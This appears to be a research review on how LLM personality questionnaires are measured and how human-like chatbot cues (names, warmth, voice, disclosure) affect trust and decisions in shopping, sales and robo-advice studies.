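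### How far to trust the personality tests

Researchers usually test a model's personality with a questionnaire written for people. The model rates statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 to 5. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness (human average 3.55) and 2.11 on neuroticism (human average 3.04).

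The most favourable evidence comes from a study in which researchers led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the study's method the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots.

In November 2026, psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff in Mainz, Germany, published a comparison of models with people. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes how they gave questionnaires and open-ended questions in German to 70 people and seven models, mostly older ones such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3, and questioned each model ten times. The models' self-descriptions were fairly stable across the ten rounds and showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's.

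PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that models tend to give socially desirable answers on personality tests, as a job applicant might, and that the tendency is stronger in larger and newer models. Training may be part of the cause. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training to follow instructions and found that the trained versions scored higher on desirable traits.

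Stable answers are weak evidence of a personality in any case, because a model that always picks 4 is perfectly stable. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated traits from this kind of *response bias* by comparing opposite statements. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". On a scale with midpoint 3, let *F* be the average answer to the first kind of statement and *R* the average answer to the second. Then:

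trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

A calm respondent who answers 2 to a neuroticism statement and 4 to its opposite has a trait score of 2 and no bias. A respondent who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of neuroticism statement tended to agree less with the opposite kind (a correlation of −0.82). Across 56 models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The commercial models, which were the most capable, were less biased but still showed some bias.

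Zierahn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 244 models. Differences between models made up only 3 percent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were so closely correlated that they were practically one trait. A ranking of chatbots by extraversion therefore probably means very little. By contrast, prompting with the Trait Modulation Keys moved scores from the bottom third of the scale to the top third. The questionnaire included reversed items, so a habit of agreeing can't easily explain the change.

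*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model a persona changed its answers to personality questionnaires as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

The personality that readers see in an assistant's text probably affects their trust more than the model's answers about itself. The Mainz team also had ten people rate the self-descriptions, and these raters scored the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait, particularly emotional stability. They could still tell which texts came from a machine 83 percent of the time, often from their length and stilted, analytical language.

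## Which cues make an assistant seem human and whether they raise trust

Designers can easily add a name, a photograph and a chatty manner to an assistant, and researchers have expected such cues to raise trust since at least Qiu and Benbasat's 2009 work on shopping agents. This expectation assumes that the cues make an assistant seem more human and that people trust it more as a result. Recent experiments mostly support the first assumption, although the effects are small. The evidence for the second is much weaker.

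### Writing style matters more than a name or a photograph

Reani and colleagues varied the adviser's name, picture and writing style independently in their investment experiment to separate cues that usually come together. This produced eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), and each of the 1,256 participants, more than 90 percent of them in the United States, talked to one version. On-screen prompts led them through a conversation about investing their savings, which ended with a concrete recommendation.

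The table compares average human-likeness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the two forms of each cue. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the cue had no effect.

| Cue | Human-like form | Machine-like form | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | .005 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | .050 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | .934 |

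The friendly style had the largest effect, the photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had no detectable effect. This may be because participants take in the name at a glance but read the adviser's sentences throughout the conversation. The style cue also had more features than the others, including small talk and dots on the screen while the adviser was "thinking".

A human face and name did not make an adviser seem more human when it still wrote like a machine. The fully human-like version scored 0.65 points higher on humanness than this mixture and 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like version, so the mixture seemed, if anything, slightly less human than the fully machine-like version#156.

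In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then described what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 percent) and how fast it replied (22.5 percent). Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, yet 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. Apparently, people may attribute qualities to a chatbot when asked about them that they would not attribute to it unprompted. The comment percentages are rough because an LLM sorted the comments and the two people who coded a sample by hand often disagreed.

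Hardly anyone mentioned warmth either, but it has a clear effect when researchers vary it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people with an average age of 21 had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the prompt set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the other 57, it varied *cognitive empathy* (working out what someone thinks or feels) and *affective empathy* (sharing the feeling). Each participant rated all nine combinations on seven-point scales. The table shows how the average ratings changed from one level to the next.

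| Quality | Human-likeness, minimal to medium | Human-likeness, medium to maximal | Trust, minimal to medium | Trust, medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.02 | +0.29 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Competence | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | +1.97 | +0.34 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.33 | +0.04 | +0.53 | −0.02 |
| Affective empathy | +0.46 | +0.02 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

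Warmth and cognitive empathy changed all six of the study's main ratings, making the chatbot seem more human, trustworthy, useful and similar to the user, closer to the user, and less frustrating. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. The only significant effect in the table between the medium and maximal levels is that of competence on trust.

The topic of a conversation also affects how human a chatbot seems. Kadambi and colleagues assigned topics at random. In the warmth-and-competence group, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more human (4.09 on average) than people who discussed biology or American history (3.32). The empathy group showed a similar difference. The study found no detectable difference in trust between the topics. If a company gives the same personality to a relationship adviser and a history tutor, users will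 probably find the relationship adviser more human.

### Trust when people meet only one version

The eight versions of the investment adviser did not differ detectably in cognitive trust (p = .604) or affective trust (p = .275), even though people who found their adviser more human trusted it more. The adviser's design accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in perceived human-likeness, and the rest was among people who saw the same version. The correlations between perceived human-likeness and trust therefore mostly reflect different impressions of the same version, which a designer can't control.

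Reani and colleagues defend their focus on perceived human-likeness on the grounds that designers rarely copy an experiment's exact cues, and that a given level of perceived human-likeness should have similar effects whatever produced it. But designers can change that level only through cues, and any gain in trust from changing them was too small for this study to detect. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that human-like design raises trust.

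*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* also reports a test of trust with real money. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and varied two groups of cues. The design cues were a human emoji and a name such as Alex in place of a robot emoji, informal language, uneven reply lengths and pauses before replying. The sociability cues were empathy, warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. Each group alone raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised it by 0.39, roughly the sum of the separate effects.

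Participants then played a *trust game*. Each received 100 points, which could be exchanged for money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. For example, if a participant sent 50 points, the chatbot received 150. The participant then finished with 125 points if the chatbot returned 75, or 50 points if it returned nothing.

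Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (p = .969). Further tests indicated that any difference was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment was large enough to rule out even a modest effect. The most human-like version did lead people to send more messages, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations.

Participants who sent points were betting that the chatbot would share, which is quite different from trusting its advice. The researchers also told them that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, and this may have outweighed any impression of friendliness. The conversations were casual and did not lead to a recommendation. The result is strong evidence against a general rise in trust after a short chat, but people may respond differently when they want help with a pension.

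Designers might also try to earn trust by displaying what an assistant can do. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. The panel contained either just a summary or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. About half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

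People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the extra functions had no detectable effect on how intelligent or human the assistant seemed, or on trust in its ability, integrity or benevolence (goodwill towards the user). The explanation had no reliable effect on any of these either. The trust questions were about the assistant's work on this one post, so the study doesn't show whether seeing one function work well leads people to trust another.

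Among participants who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human thought it had more goodwill, but not detectably more ability or integrity. On average, participants rated its human-likeness at only 2.6 out of 7 and its ability at 5.4, so people can be quite confident in a tool that hardly seems human to them.

### Trust when people compare several versions

Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth raised trust, but competence raised it more than three times as much. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* reports much stronger effects of human-like cues in medical chatbots. In this experiment, 80 people rated chatbots with three levels of human-like appearance, with and without empathic replies. Both cues raised trust strongly, and empathic replies raised it more when the chatbot looked more human.

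In both of these studies, each participant rated several versions, whereas the experiments that found no difference in trust gave each participant only one. Someone who has just used a cold chatbot will notice the warmth of the next one, and may also guess that the researchers are studying it. A participant who uses only David can't compare it with bot#156. This difference in design probably explains a good part of the disagreement, though the studies also differed in their cues and subjects. Most people use one assistant at a time, so the single-version experiments seem closer to everyday use. The comparisons may better predict how people choose between two assistants, or how they react when an update changes a familiar one.

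The small gains above the medium level suggest that warmth may also matter only up to a point. GPT-4o is sociable even with a plain prompt, so every version in the trust-game experiment may already have been warm enough. This can't easily explain the result of the investment experiment, because bot#156 was designed to be distant.

The warmer replies in Kadambi and colleagues' study may also have had better content, which could explain some of the gain in trust. A live model wrote them, and people rated the chatbot's competence 0.44 points higher at medium warmth than at minimal warmth. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seems less human and more frustrating. Their tests give little support for this, since they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence, and warmth reduced frustration on average.

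*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five smaller studies of human-like qualities. Four were experiments, and several of these found no effect on trust or found one only under certain conditions. In one, warmth gained more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, but the reverse was true when it was machine-like. Another examined whether people accepted advice, which most of the work described here did not. Presenting the system as human affected acceptance only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. The fifth study questioned long-term users of virtual assistants, and those who saw their assistant as more human also thought it had more integrity. As in the investment experiment, the clearest positive result came from comparing people's impressions.

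### Differences between countries

How human the same chatbot seems can vary by country. In the study of 1,100 people, those in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated GPT-4o's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, while those in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States rated it 3.29.

The effects of adding cues also seemed to vary by country. In the trust-game experiment, the most human-like version seemed significantly more human than the plainest one to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to those in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, human-like design also raised how much people said they trusted the chatbot, how willing they were to use it again and how much they saw it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the human-like design features without the sociable manner.

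These national results are much less certain than the average across countries. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers labelled the comparisons exploratory. Six outcomes, six countries and three human-like versions give 108 estimates, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The Brazilian results are a little more convincing because several measures rose together, but people who like a chatbot will probably rate it highly on all of them.

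The researchers suggest that Japanese users are familiar with human-like machines, expect more of them and notice when they fall short. The informal language may also have contributed, since a tone that seems friendly in Portuguese may seem rude in Japanese. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the informal language together with the name, the emoji and the pauses.

### Voice

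Speech conveys pitch, pace and mood as well as words, so it might make an assistant seem more human than text does. Cohn and colleagues (2024) varied an LLM system's wording and whether people heard its replies or only read them. According to Reani and colleagues' summary, people who saw the system as more human thought its information more accurate, and this perceived accuracy was associated with less concern about the consequences of misinformation. The experiment predates today's much more capable models.

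*Talking body* describes several earlier studies of voice. In one, people trusted an agent more when its voice sounded as if the speaker were smiling, and their trust stayed higher even when they had evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. This is more worrying than high initial trust, because people normally correct first impressions through experience. Another study found no direct effect of human-likeness on trust in voice assistants, but people found a human-like assistant more appealing as company or as a partner for tasks, and those who felt this appeal trusted it more.

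KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues. People who found their assistant more human enjoyed using it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in using it and were less inclined to give it up. Once the researchers accounted for enjoyment, they found no direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk. According to Chen, perceived risk falls faster as people become more comfortable.

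A survey of existing users cannot fully support the headline. People who enjoy their assistant may come to hear it as more human, and people who worry little about privacy may find it easier to enjoy. The survey also asked about the technology's security, but someone who never thinks about who might obtain their recordings could still be very sceptical of the assistant's advice.

### Whether a human-like adviser makes its advice seem safer

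If a recommendation seems safe, people have less reason to check it. Reani and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation. They write in their abstract that human-likeness indirectly reduced perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust.

Their regression results support this only for cognitive trust. With the other measurements held constant, each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.36 points less perceived risk, but each extra point of affective trust went with about 0.11 points more. The link with affective trust was barely significant (p = .048) and lost significance when the researchers accounted for financial knowledge.

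The published figures let us add up the separate links between perceived human-likeness and perceived risk. In each multiplication below, the first number is the extra trust per point of human-likeness, and the second is the change in perceived risk per point of that trust.

| Link | Calculation | Change in perceived risk per point of human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × −0.359 | −0.078 |
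| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.042 |
| Through neither kind of trust | | +0.120 |
| Total | | +0.084 |

People who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier overall. Cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk, but the other two links outweighed it. These links are all weak correlations, and together the measurements accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

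Reani and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between warmth and risk. Emotional language from a financial adviser may sound like a sales pitch, or an adviser that seems almost but not quite human may make people uneasy. The first seems more plausible for investment advice, but the experiment tested neither.

They also conclude that people who know more about finance are less swayed by human-like cues. Among participants who rated their own knowledge at about 2.3 out of 7, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.25 points more cognitive trust. Among those who rated it at about 5.6, each extra point went with 0.17 points more. These figures relate trust to how human the adviser seemed, so they don't show how much the cues themselves affected participants. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so some may have been confident rather than expert.

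### What the pooled studies add

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, combined the results of 65 papers about AI assistants and found an average correlation of 0.28 between human-likeness and trust. Human-likeness therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in trust. Its correlation with trust was the weakest of the seven factors they examined, compared with 0.43 for the assistant's performance and 0.42 for its perceived usefulness. The results for human-likeness also varied across studies far more than chance would explain.

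The average of 0.28 does not measure how much trust a designer gains by adding human-like cues. Zhang and colleagues pooled experiments with surveys in which people simply rated how human an assistant seemed and how much they trusted it. Many papers reported a coefficient from a statistical model, β, in place of a correlation, *r*. For coefficients of zero or more, Zhang and colleagues converted one to the other with this formula:

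*r* = 0.98β + 0.05

A study that found no relation (β = 0) would therefore enter the average as a correlation of 0.05. That distortion is small compared with 0.28. Mixing surveys and experiments is a bigger problem, because surveys can produce a sizeable correlation even where changing the design has no effect, as the investment experiment illustrates.

Other meta-analyses are similarly positive. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate correlation between human-like features and trust, including for personality and voice. The correlation was stronger for software agents than for physical robots, and stronger for agents acting as servants than for those acting as collaborators. *Talking body* cites two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 78 studies of robots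 and found a medium-sized positive effect on trust, and the other found a positive effect across 108 samples of people dealing with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the large experiments that found no effect on trust. Journals may be more willing to publish positive results, which would inflate the averages. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, but one of their two checks only estimates how many unpublished null results would cancel the average, so an average could pass it and still be too high. The other was a visual check, and the plots they present cover performance and people's intention to use an assistant, not trust.

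Culture may explain some of the variation. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot studies, reports that the link between human-likeness and trust is stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualist countries. This appears to conflict with the drop in trust in Japan, but both results could be right. People in Japan may well trust a chatbot more when they see it as more human, even if the particular cues in the trust-game experiment lowered their trust. Those cues did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human to Japanese participants.

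## Human-like agents in product recommendation, sales and robo-advice

Online shops and investment firms use chatbots to influence how customers spend and invest, and researchers can often record what the customers decide. Researchers were testing such agents long before LLMs. Most of those agents followed scripts or fixed rules, so the human-like and machine-like versions usually recommended the same thing. Many of the studies, however, only asked people what they intended to do.

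### Shopping agents and the intention to use them

*Evaluating Anthropomorphic Product Recommendation Agents* (Qiu and Benbasat, 2009) used a laboratory experiment on online shopping to test whether a body and a voice would make people relate to a recommendation agent as they might to a salesperson. The experiment varied whether the agent appeared as a humanoid figure and whether it communicated in text, a synthetic voice or a human voice. The humanoid figure and the human voice both increased social presence. People who felt more social presence trusted the agent more, enjoyed using it more and had a stronger intention to use it as a decision aid.

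In Qiu's thesis, *Designing social interactions with animated avatars and speech output* (2006), a humanoid figure made the agent seem more competent as well as more present. Trust was linked to the intention to use the agent both directly and through how useful people found it. Enjoyment was linked to intention only indirectly, through how useful and easy to use the agent seemed.

The human voice gave more social presence and enjoyment than text or the synthetic voice. Synthetic voices have improved so much since 2006 that this gap may no longer exist. A voice may also matter less for some decisions. NIM's *Do anthropomorphic chatbots influence our financial decision making* reports that giving a chatbot a voice had no effect in investment experiments. Social presence increased trust there too, but it could have a negative effect when users felt the chatbot was observing them.

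Qiu also tested whether shoppers respond better to a humanoid figure that resembles them. Shoppers, particularly women, found agents of their own ethnicity more sociable, competent and enjoyable to deal with. Shoppers also found agents of their own gender more competent and honest. They were apparently judging the agents by the stereotypes they apply to other people, since an agent's ethnicity and gender are unrelated to its product knowledge.

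These experiments measured people's intention to use the agent, not whether they bought what it recommended. A shopper may be willing to consult an agent again and still reject its recommendation.

### Following a restaurant recommendation

Laban and Araujo (2022), in *Don't Take It Personally*, came closer to measuring reliance. In their experiment, 266 people in the United States named a favourite cuisine, a budget and a location, and received restaurant recommendations. Half used "Emma", a chatbot that greeted them and wrote in the first person, and the others used a web page with buttons and icons. The researchers also told some participants that the recommendations were based on their answers ("user-initiated") and others that they were based on their online behaviour and social media information ("system-initiated"), which the system had not actually collected.

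The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with Emma than with the web page, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Told it used their answers | Told it used their online data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | +0.49 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk | −0.25 (not significant) | +0.26 (not significant) |
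| Stated likelihood of following the advice, with the other three held constant | +0.82 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Emma made people say they were more likely to follow the advice, but only when they thought it was based on their own answers. Part of the increase came from feeling more in control. People felt 0.49 points more in control with Emma, and each point went with a 0.37-point higher likelihood of following the advice. This accounts for 0.49 × 0.37 = 0.18 points on top of the 0.82. Trust did not detectably contribute to the increase.

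The explanation affected trust more clearly than Emma did. People who thought the system had used their online data trusted it about half a point less, whether they dealt with Emma or the web page, and saw more risk in using it. A shop that gives its chatbot a friendly name and then mentions the customer's browsing history could easily lose more trust than it gains.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Emma's apparent influence. The restaurants were fictional, and participants only rated how likely they were to follow the advice. The difference between the two columns was barely significant for both control (p = .045) and following the advice (p = .042). Emma also described the restaurants more attractively, in language that would be more persuasive from any source. For an expensive restaurant, the web page showed dollar signs, while Emma promised "a lavish experience".

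People also differ in how much they trust the same recommender. In *Impacts of Personal Characteristics on User Trust in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Cai, Jin and Chen, 2022), 148 people used a text chatbot to find songs. Participants trusted the chatbot more if they were generally trusting or knew more about music. Perhaps those who knew more about music could tell that the suggestions were good.

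### Robo-advisers and the allocation of money

Morana, Gnewuch and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Investment Decision-Making with Robo-Advisor Chatbots*, gave 183 people in a laboratory a robo-adviser chatbot with one of several levels of human-like design. They measured how likely people were to follow its recommendation, not how much they invested or in what. The design affected how much social presence people felt. Social presence had no detectable direct link with following the advice, but it had a positive indirect link through trust. People who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. As in the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, the researchers assigned the design but not the trust, so the link between trust and following the advice may not be causal.

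*Investment Decisions with Robo-Advisors* (Adam, Toutaoui and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment that measured how much 278 people invested. The experiment varied the robo-adviser's verbal and visual cues and whether its recommendation included a personalised *anchor*, a figure that people tend to use as a starting point for their own. The cues and the anchors increased social presence, which was linked to larger investments. The anchors also increased investments directly. A company that wants customers to invest more might do better to suggest a well-chosen amount than to add a photograph.

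The largest effects are in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020), which reports four experiments with private investors. Participants answered questions about their finances, goals and attitude to risk, either on an ordinary web form or in a chat with a robo-adviser. The questions and their order were the same in both.

In the first experiment, 307 people used the form, a plain chatbot, or a friendly chatbot that used emoticons and acknowledged answers with remarks such as "Great, thanks!". Affective trust averaged 3.27 out of 7 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chatbot and 4.37 for the friendly one, so the chat format added 0.63 points and the friendly cues another 0.47. This is better evidence for human-like cues than most single-version experiments provide, but the trust scale may exaggerate the effect. For one item, participants rated whether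 the system had shown "a warm and caring attitude", which is close to rating whether they had noticed the friendly remarks.

The other three experiments compared only the form and the friendly chatbot. The table shows what people decided.

| Decision | Web form | Friendly chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of 100,000 virtual coins invested | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| People who invested all their coins | 7.8% | 19.4% |
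| People who accepted a portfolio opposite to their risk profile | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| Share placed in costlier funds on the adviser's suggestion | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| The same, after a warning about the adviser's interests | 32.5% | 39.7% |

People allocated money differently, but little of it was real. In the coin experiment, the researchers picked one of the 309 participants at random and paid that person 1 percent of any profit, so a profit of 8,000 coins would have earned 80 dollars. Coins that people kept earned nothing, and the rules as described did not make anyone pay for a loss, so investing everything was a sensible way to play. The chatbot's users were more willing to hand over their coins, but this doesn't show they relied on it too much.

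The experiment with the wrong portfolio does suggest over-reliance. The researchers gave 154 investors a recommendation that contradicted their answers. Cautious people received a portfolio heavy in shares, and people who were comfortable with risk received a conservative one. The friendly chatbot increased acceptance from 38.0 to 71.2 percent among cautious investors and from 44.0 to 80.0 percent among the others. The mismatch was probably less serious for some participants than for others, because the researchers split people at the midpoint of the risk scale. Someone just below it would have counted as cautious without being very cautious.

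In the last experiment, the adviser told 259 investors that a good portfolio would have 30 percent in actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market. It then suggested increasing that share, even though this would raise the annual fees. Users of the form hardly moved from 30 percent, but users of the chatbot raised the share to 44.0 percent. Some participants first saw a prominent warning that the adviser might be programmed to act in the company's interest. Chatbot users who saw it chose 39.7 percent. The 4.3-point difference was not significant, so the warning may have helped a little or not at all.

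Hildebrand and Bergner attribute these decisions to affective trust, but they measured trust after people had decided. The comparison also doesn't isolate human-likeness, because the chatbot had turn-taking as well as friendly remarks, and people spent longer with it (an average of 288 seconds across the four studies, compared with 162 for the form). Someone who has spent nearly five minutes answering an adviser's questions may feel that the resulting portfolio must suit them. This would help explain why Reani and colleagues found no difference in trust between their eight versions, all of which held a conversation.

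A friendlier adviser can also lead to worse decisions by discouraging people from using it. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, studied the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. For example, an investor might have bought two shares for 100 dollars each, with one now worth 120 dollars and the other 80. Many people will sell the first and keep the second to avoid admitting a mistake, although the purchase price doesn't affect which share will do better next.

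Participants traded over several rounds, and their earnings depended on their choices. In the first of two experiments, access to a robo-adviser reduced the disposition effect, mainly because people became more willing to sell at a loss. In the second, one adviser had a name and answered typed questions such as "What assets should I buy?", while the other displayed its advice when people clicked a button. Both gave the same advice, but people asked the human-like adviser for it less often and showed a stronger disposition effect. When the researchers had both advisers send their advice automatically, the difference disappeared.

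Back and colleagues suggest that asking for help from something human-like makes people feel dependent or incompetent. That may be right, but people might have asked less often simply because typing a question takes more effort than clicking a button. Testing a version with a name, a friendly manner and a button would help separate the two explanations. In either case, most other experiments could not have detected this drawback because they showed every participant the advice.

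### Telling customers that the caller is a chatbot

Customers of a real company have their own money at stake and usually don't know they are in an experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) used data on more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The calls were highly structured, which suited a scripted chatbot.

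When the company did not reveal that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

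This effect is far larger than any that a name or photograph has produced in the laboratory. The likely reason is that laboratory participants generally know they are talking to software, whichever version they get, whereas customers who heard no disclosure could take the caller for a person. Luo and colleagues therefore show how much it can matter whether customers know they are dealing with a machine, but not that making the machine more human-like would increase sales when customers already know what it is.

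Disclosing the chatbot's identity later in the call hurt sales less, and customers with previous experience of AI reacted less negatively. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so early disclosure might reduce sales less today. Many customers may also have been reacting to the automated sales call itself, which most people dislike, and might not mind a chatbot they had contacted themselves.

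### Humanising a chatbot that buys used clothes

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, tested human-like cues on customers who had started the conversation. An American retailer bought used women's clothing through Facebook Messenger. A chatbot asked customers what they wanted to sell, made a cash offer and, if they accepted, collected their details and produced a shipping label. The researchers randomly gave each customer any combination of three cues:

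- **Social presence:** the chatbot introduced itself with a human name, wrote informally, and showed typing indicators and read receipts.
- **Delay:** it replied at the speed of someone typing 70 words a minute.
- **Humour:** it told a joke just before making its offer.

The main outcome was *conversion*, defined as completing the process and obtaining a shipping label. The table gives the estimated conversion rates among 323 customers.

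| Number of cues | Conversion rate | Difference from no cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | |
| One | 9.3% | +6.7 points (p < .10) |
| Two | 7.6% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Three | 13.4% | +10.8 points (p < .05) |

The fivefold increase is based on small numbers, as only about 27 customers converted in all. Each customer had a 50% chance of seeing each cue, so roughly 40 would have had no cues and another 40 all three. The lowest rate in the table therefore corresponds to perhaps one conversion, and the highest to perhaps five or six.

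The researchers then compared the plain chatbot with one that had only the social presence cues, in a larger, simpler experiment with 546 customers. The cues raised conversion by about 5 percentage points (p = .046). The result is only just significant, but it is a second positive result with new customers and a more believable estimate of what a company might gain.

The cues also made customers more sensitive to the price. The retailer normally offered 3.50 dollars per item, and the researchers varied this at random. With no cues, there was no detectable link between the offer and conversion. With all three, customers were considerably more likely to accept a higher offer than a lower one. The published estimates give the advantage of the fully human-like chatbot over the plain one, in percentage points:

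advantage = 10.9 + 21.1 × (offer − average offer)

The advantage is 10.9 points at an average offer and 32 points when the offer is a dollar per item higher, but it disappears when the offer is about 52 cents lower. The exact figures are very uncertain because there were so few conversions, but the pattern makes sense. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people judge a human-like agent's offer as they would a person's, by asking whether it is fair. If so, a friendly manner would help a company mainly when it offers a good price.

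Customers' willingness to give personal information may explain part of the gain. After making the offer, the chatbot asked for the size of the shipping box, then for an address, a legal name and a telephone number. With no human-like cues, 9.3 percent of customers gave the box size but only 2.3 percent gave their telephone number. With three cues, the estimates for both were 15.9 percent, so hardly any customers left between the two questions. These percentages again represent a handful of people, and Schanke and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

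The chatbot in this experiment gave no advice. Customers decided whether to accept money for clothes they already wanted to sell, and the researchers did not measure their trust. This may help to reconcile the result with the laboratory experiments that found no effect on trust. A typing indicator or a joke might keep customers in the conversation long enough to complete a sale without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

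### Why disclosure helped one chatbot and hurt another

Schanke and colleagues also asked 52 online workers to try the fully human-like chatbot, either with its human name or with the title "Customer Service Chatbot". They liked it more with the title (p < .10). The evidence is weak, but it is the opposite of the result from the sales calls.

The difference may depend on whether people would otherwise believe they were dealing with a person. In a separate test, the clothing chatbot scored 2.97 out of 6 for human-likeness, compared with 3.93 for human staff doing the same job. Customers probably realised quite soon that it was a machine, so giving it a human name helped little and may have seemed deceptive. The sales chatbot had a short, structured conversation by telephone and evidently passed for a competent worker, so disclosing that it was a machine could do much more harm.

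A human name can also raise expectations that a scripted agent then fails to meet. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, found that human-like chatbots could lower already angry customers' satisfaction, opinion of the company and intention to buy from it again. Someone with a missing parcel is likely to be in a worse mood than someone selling old clothes, and may be infuriated by a joke that the seller would enjoy. A company that gives every chatbot the same cheerful personality could therefore increase its sales but lose customers who come to it with complaints.

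### What researchers have retested with language models

LLMs could change these results in either direction. They can hold unscripted conversations, so they are less likely to disappoint people who expect a human-like agent to understand them. But human-like cues may add less to an LLM, which already writes like a person, than they did to clumsy scripted agents.

Researchers have done little to find out. Mahmud, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems*, reviewed 23 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Eighteen of them measured users' satisfaction but only six measured trust, and most relied on questionnaires after the conversation. At least three of the recommenders ran on LLMs:

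- **Music:** 12 people kept diaries about a GPT-based recommender. Some found that it encouraged reflection and gave emotional support, but its poor memory and generic replies frustrated them.
- **Nutrition:** 50 people tried a GPT-based assistant, which received a satisfaction score of 96 percent. There was no other version to compare it with.
- **Films:** 27 people used a recommender with or without personalisation. Among those with the personalised version, 40 percent agreed with every positive statement about it, compared with 10 percent of the others.

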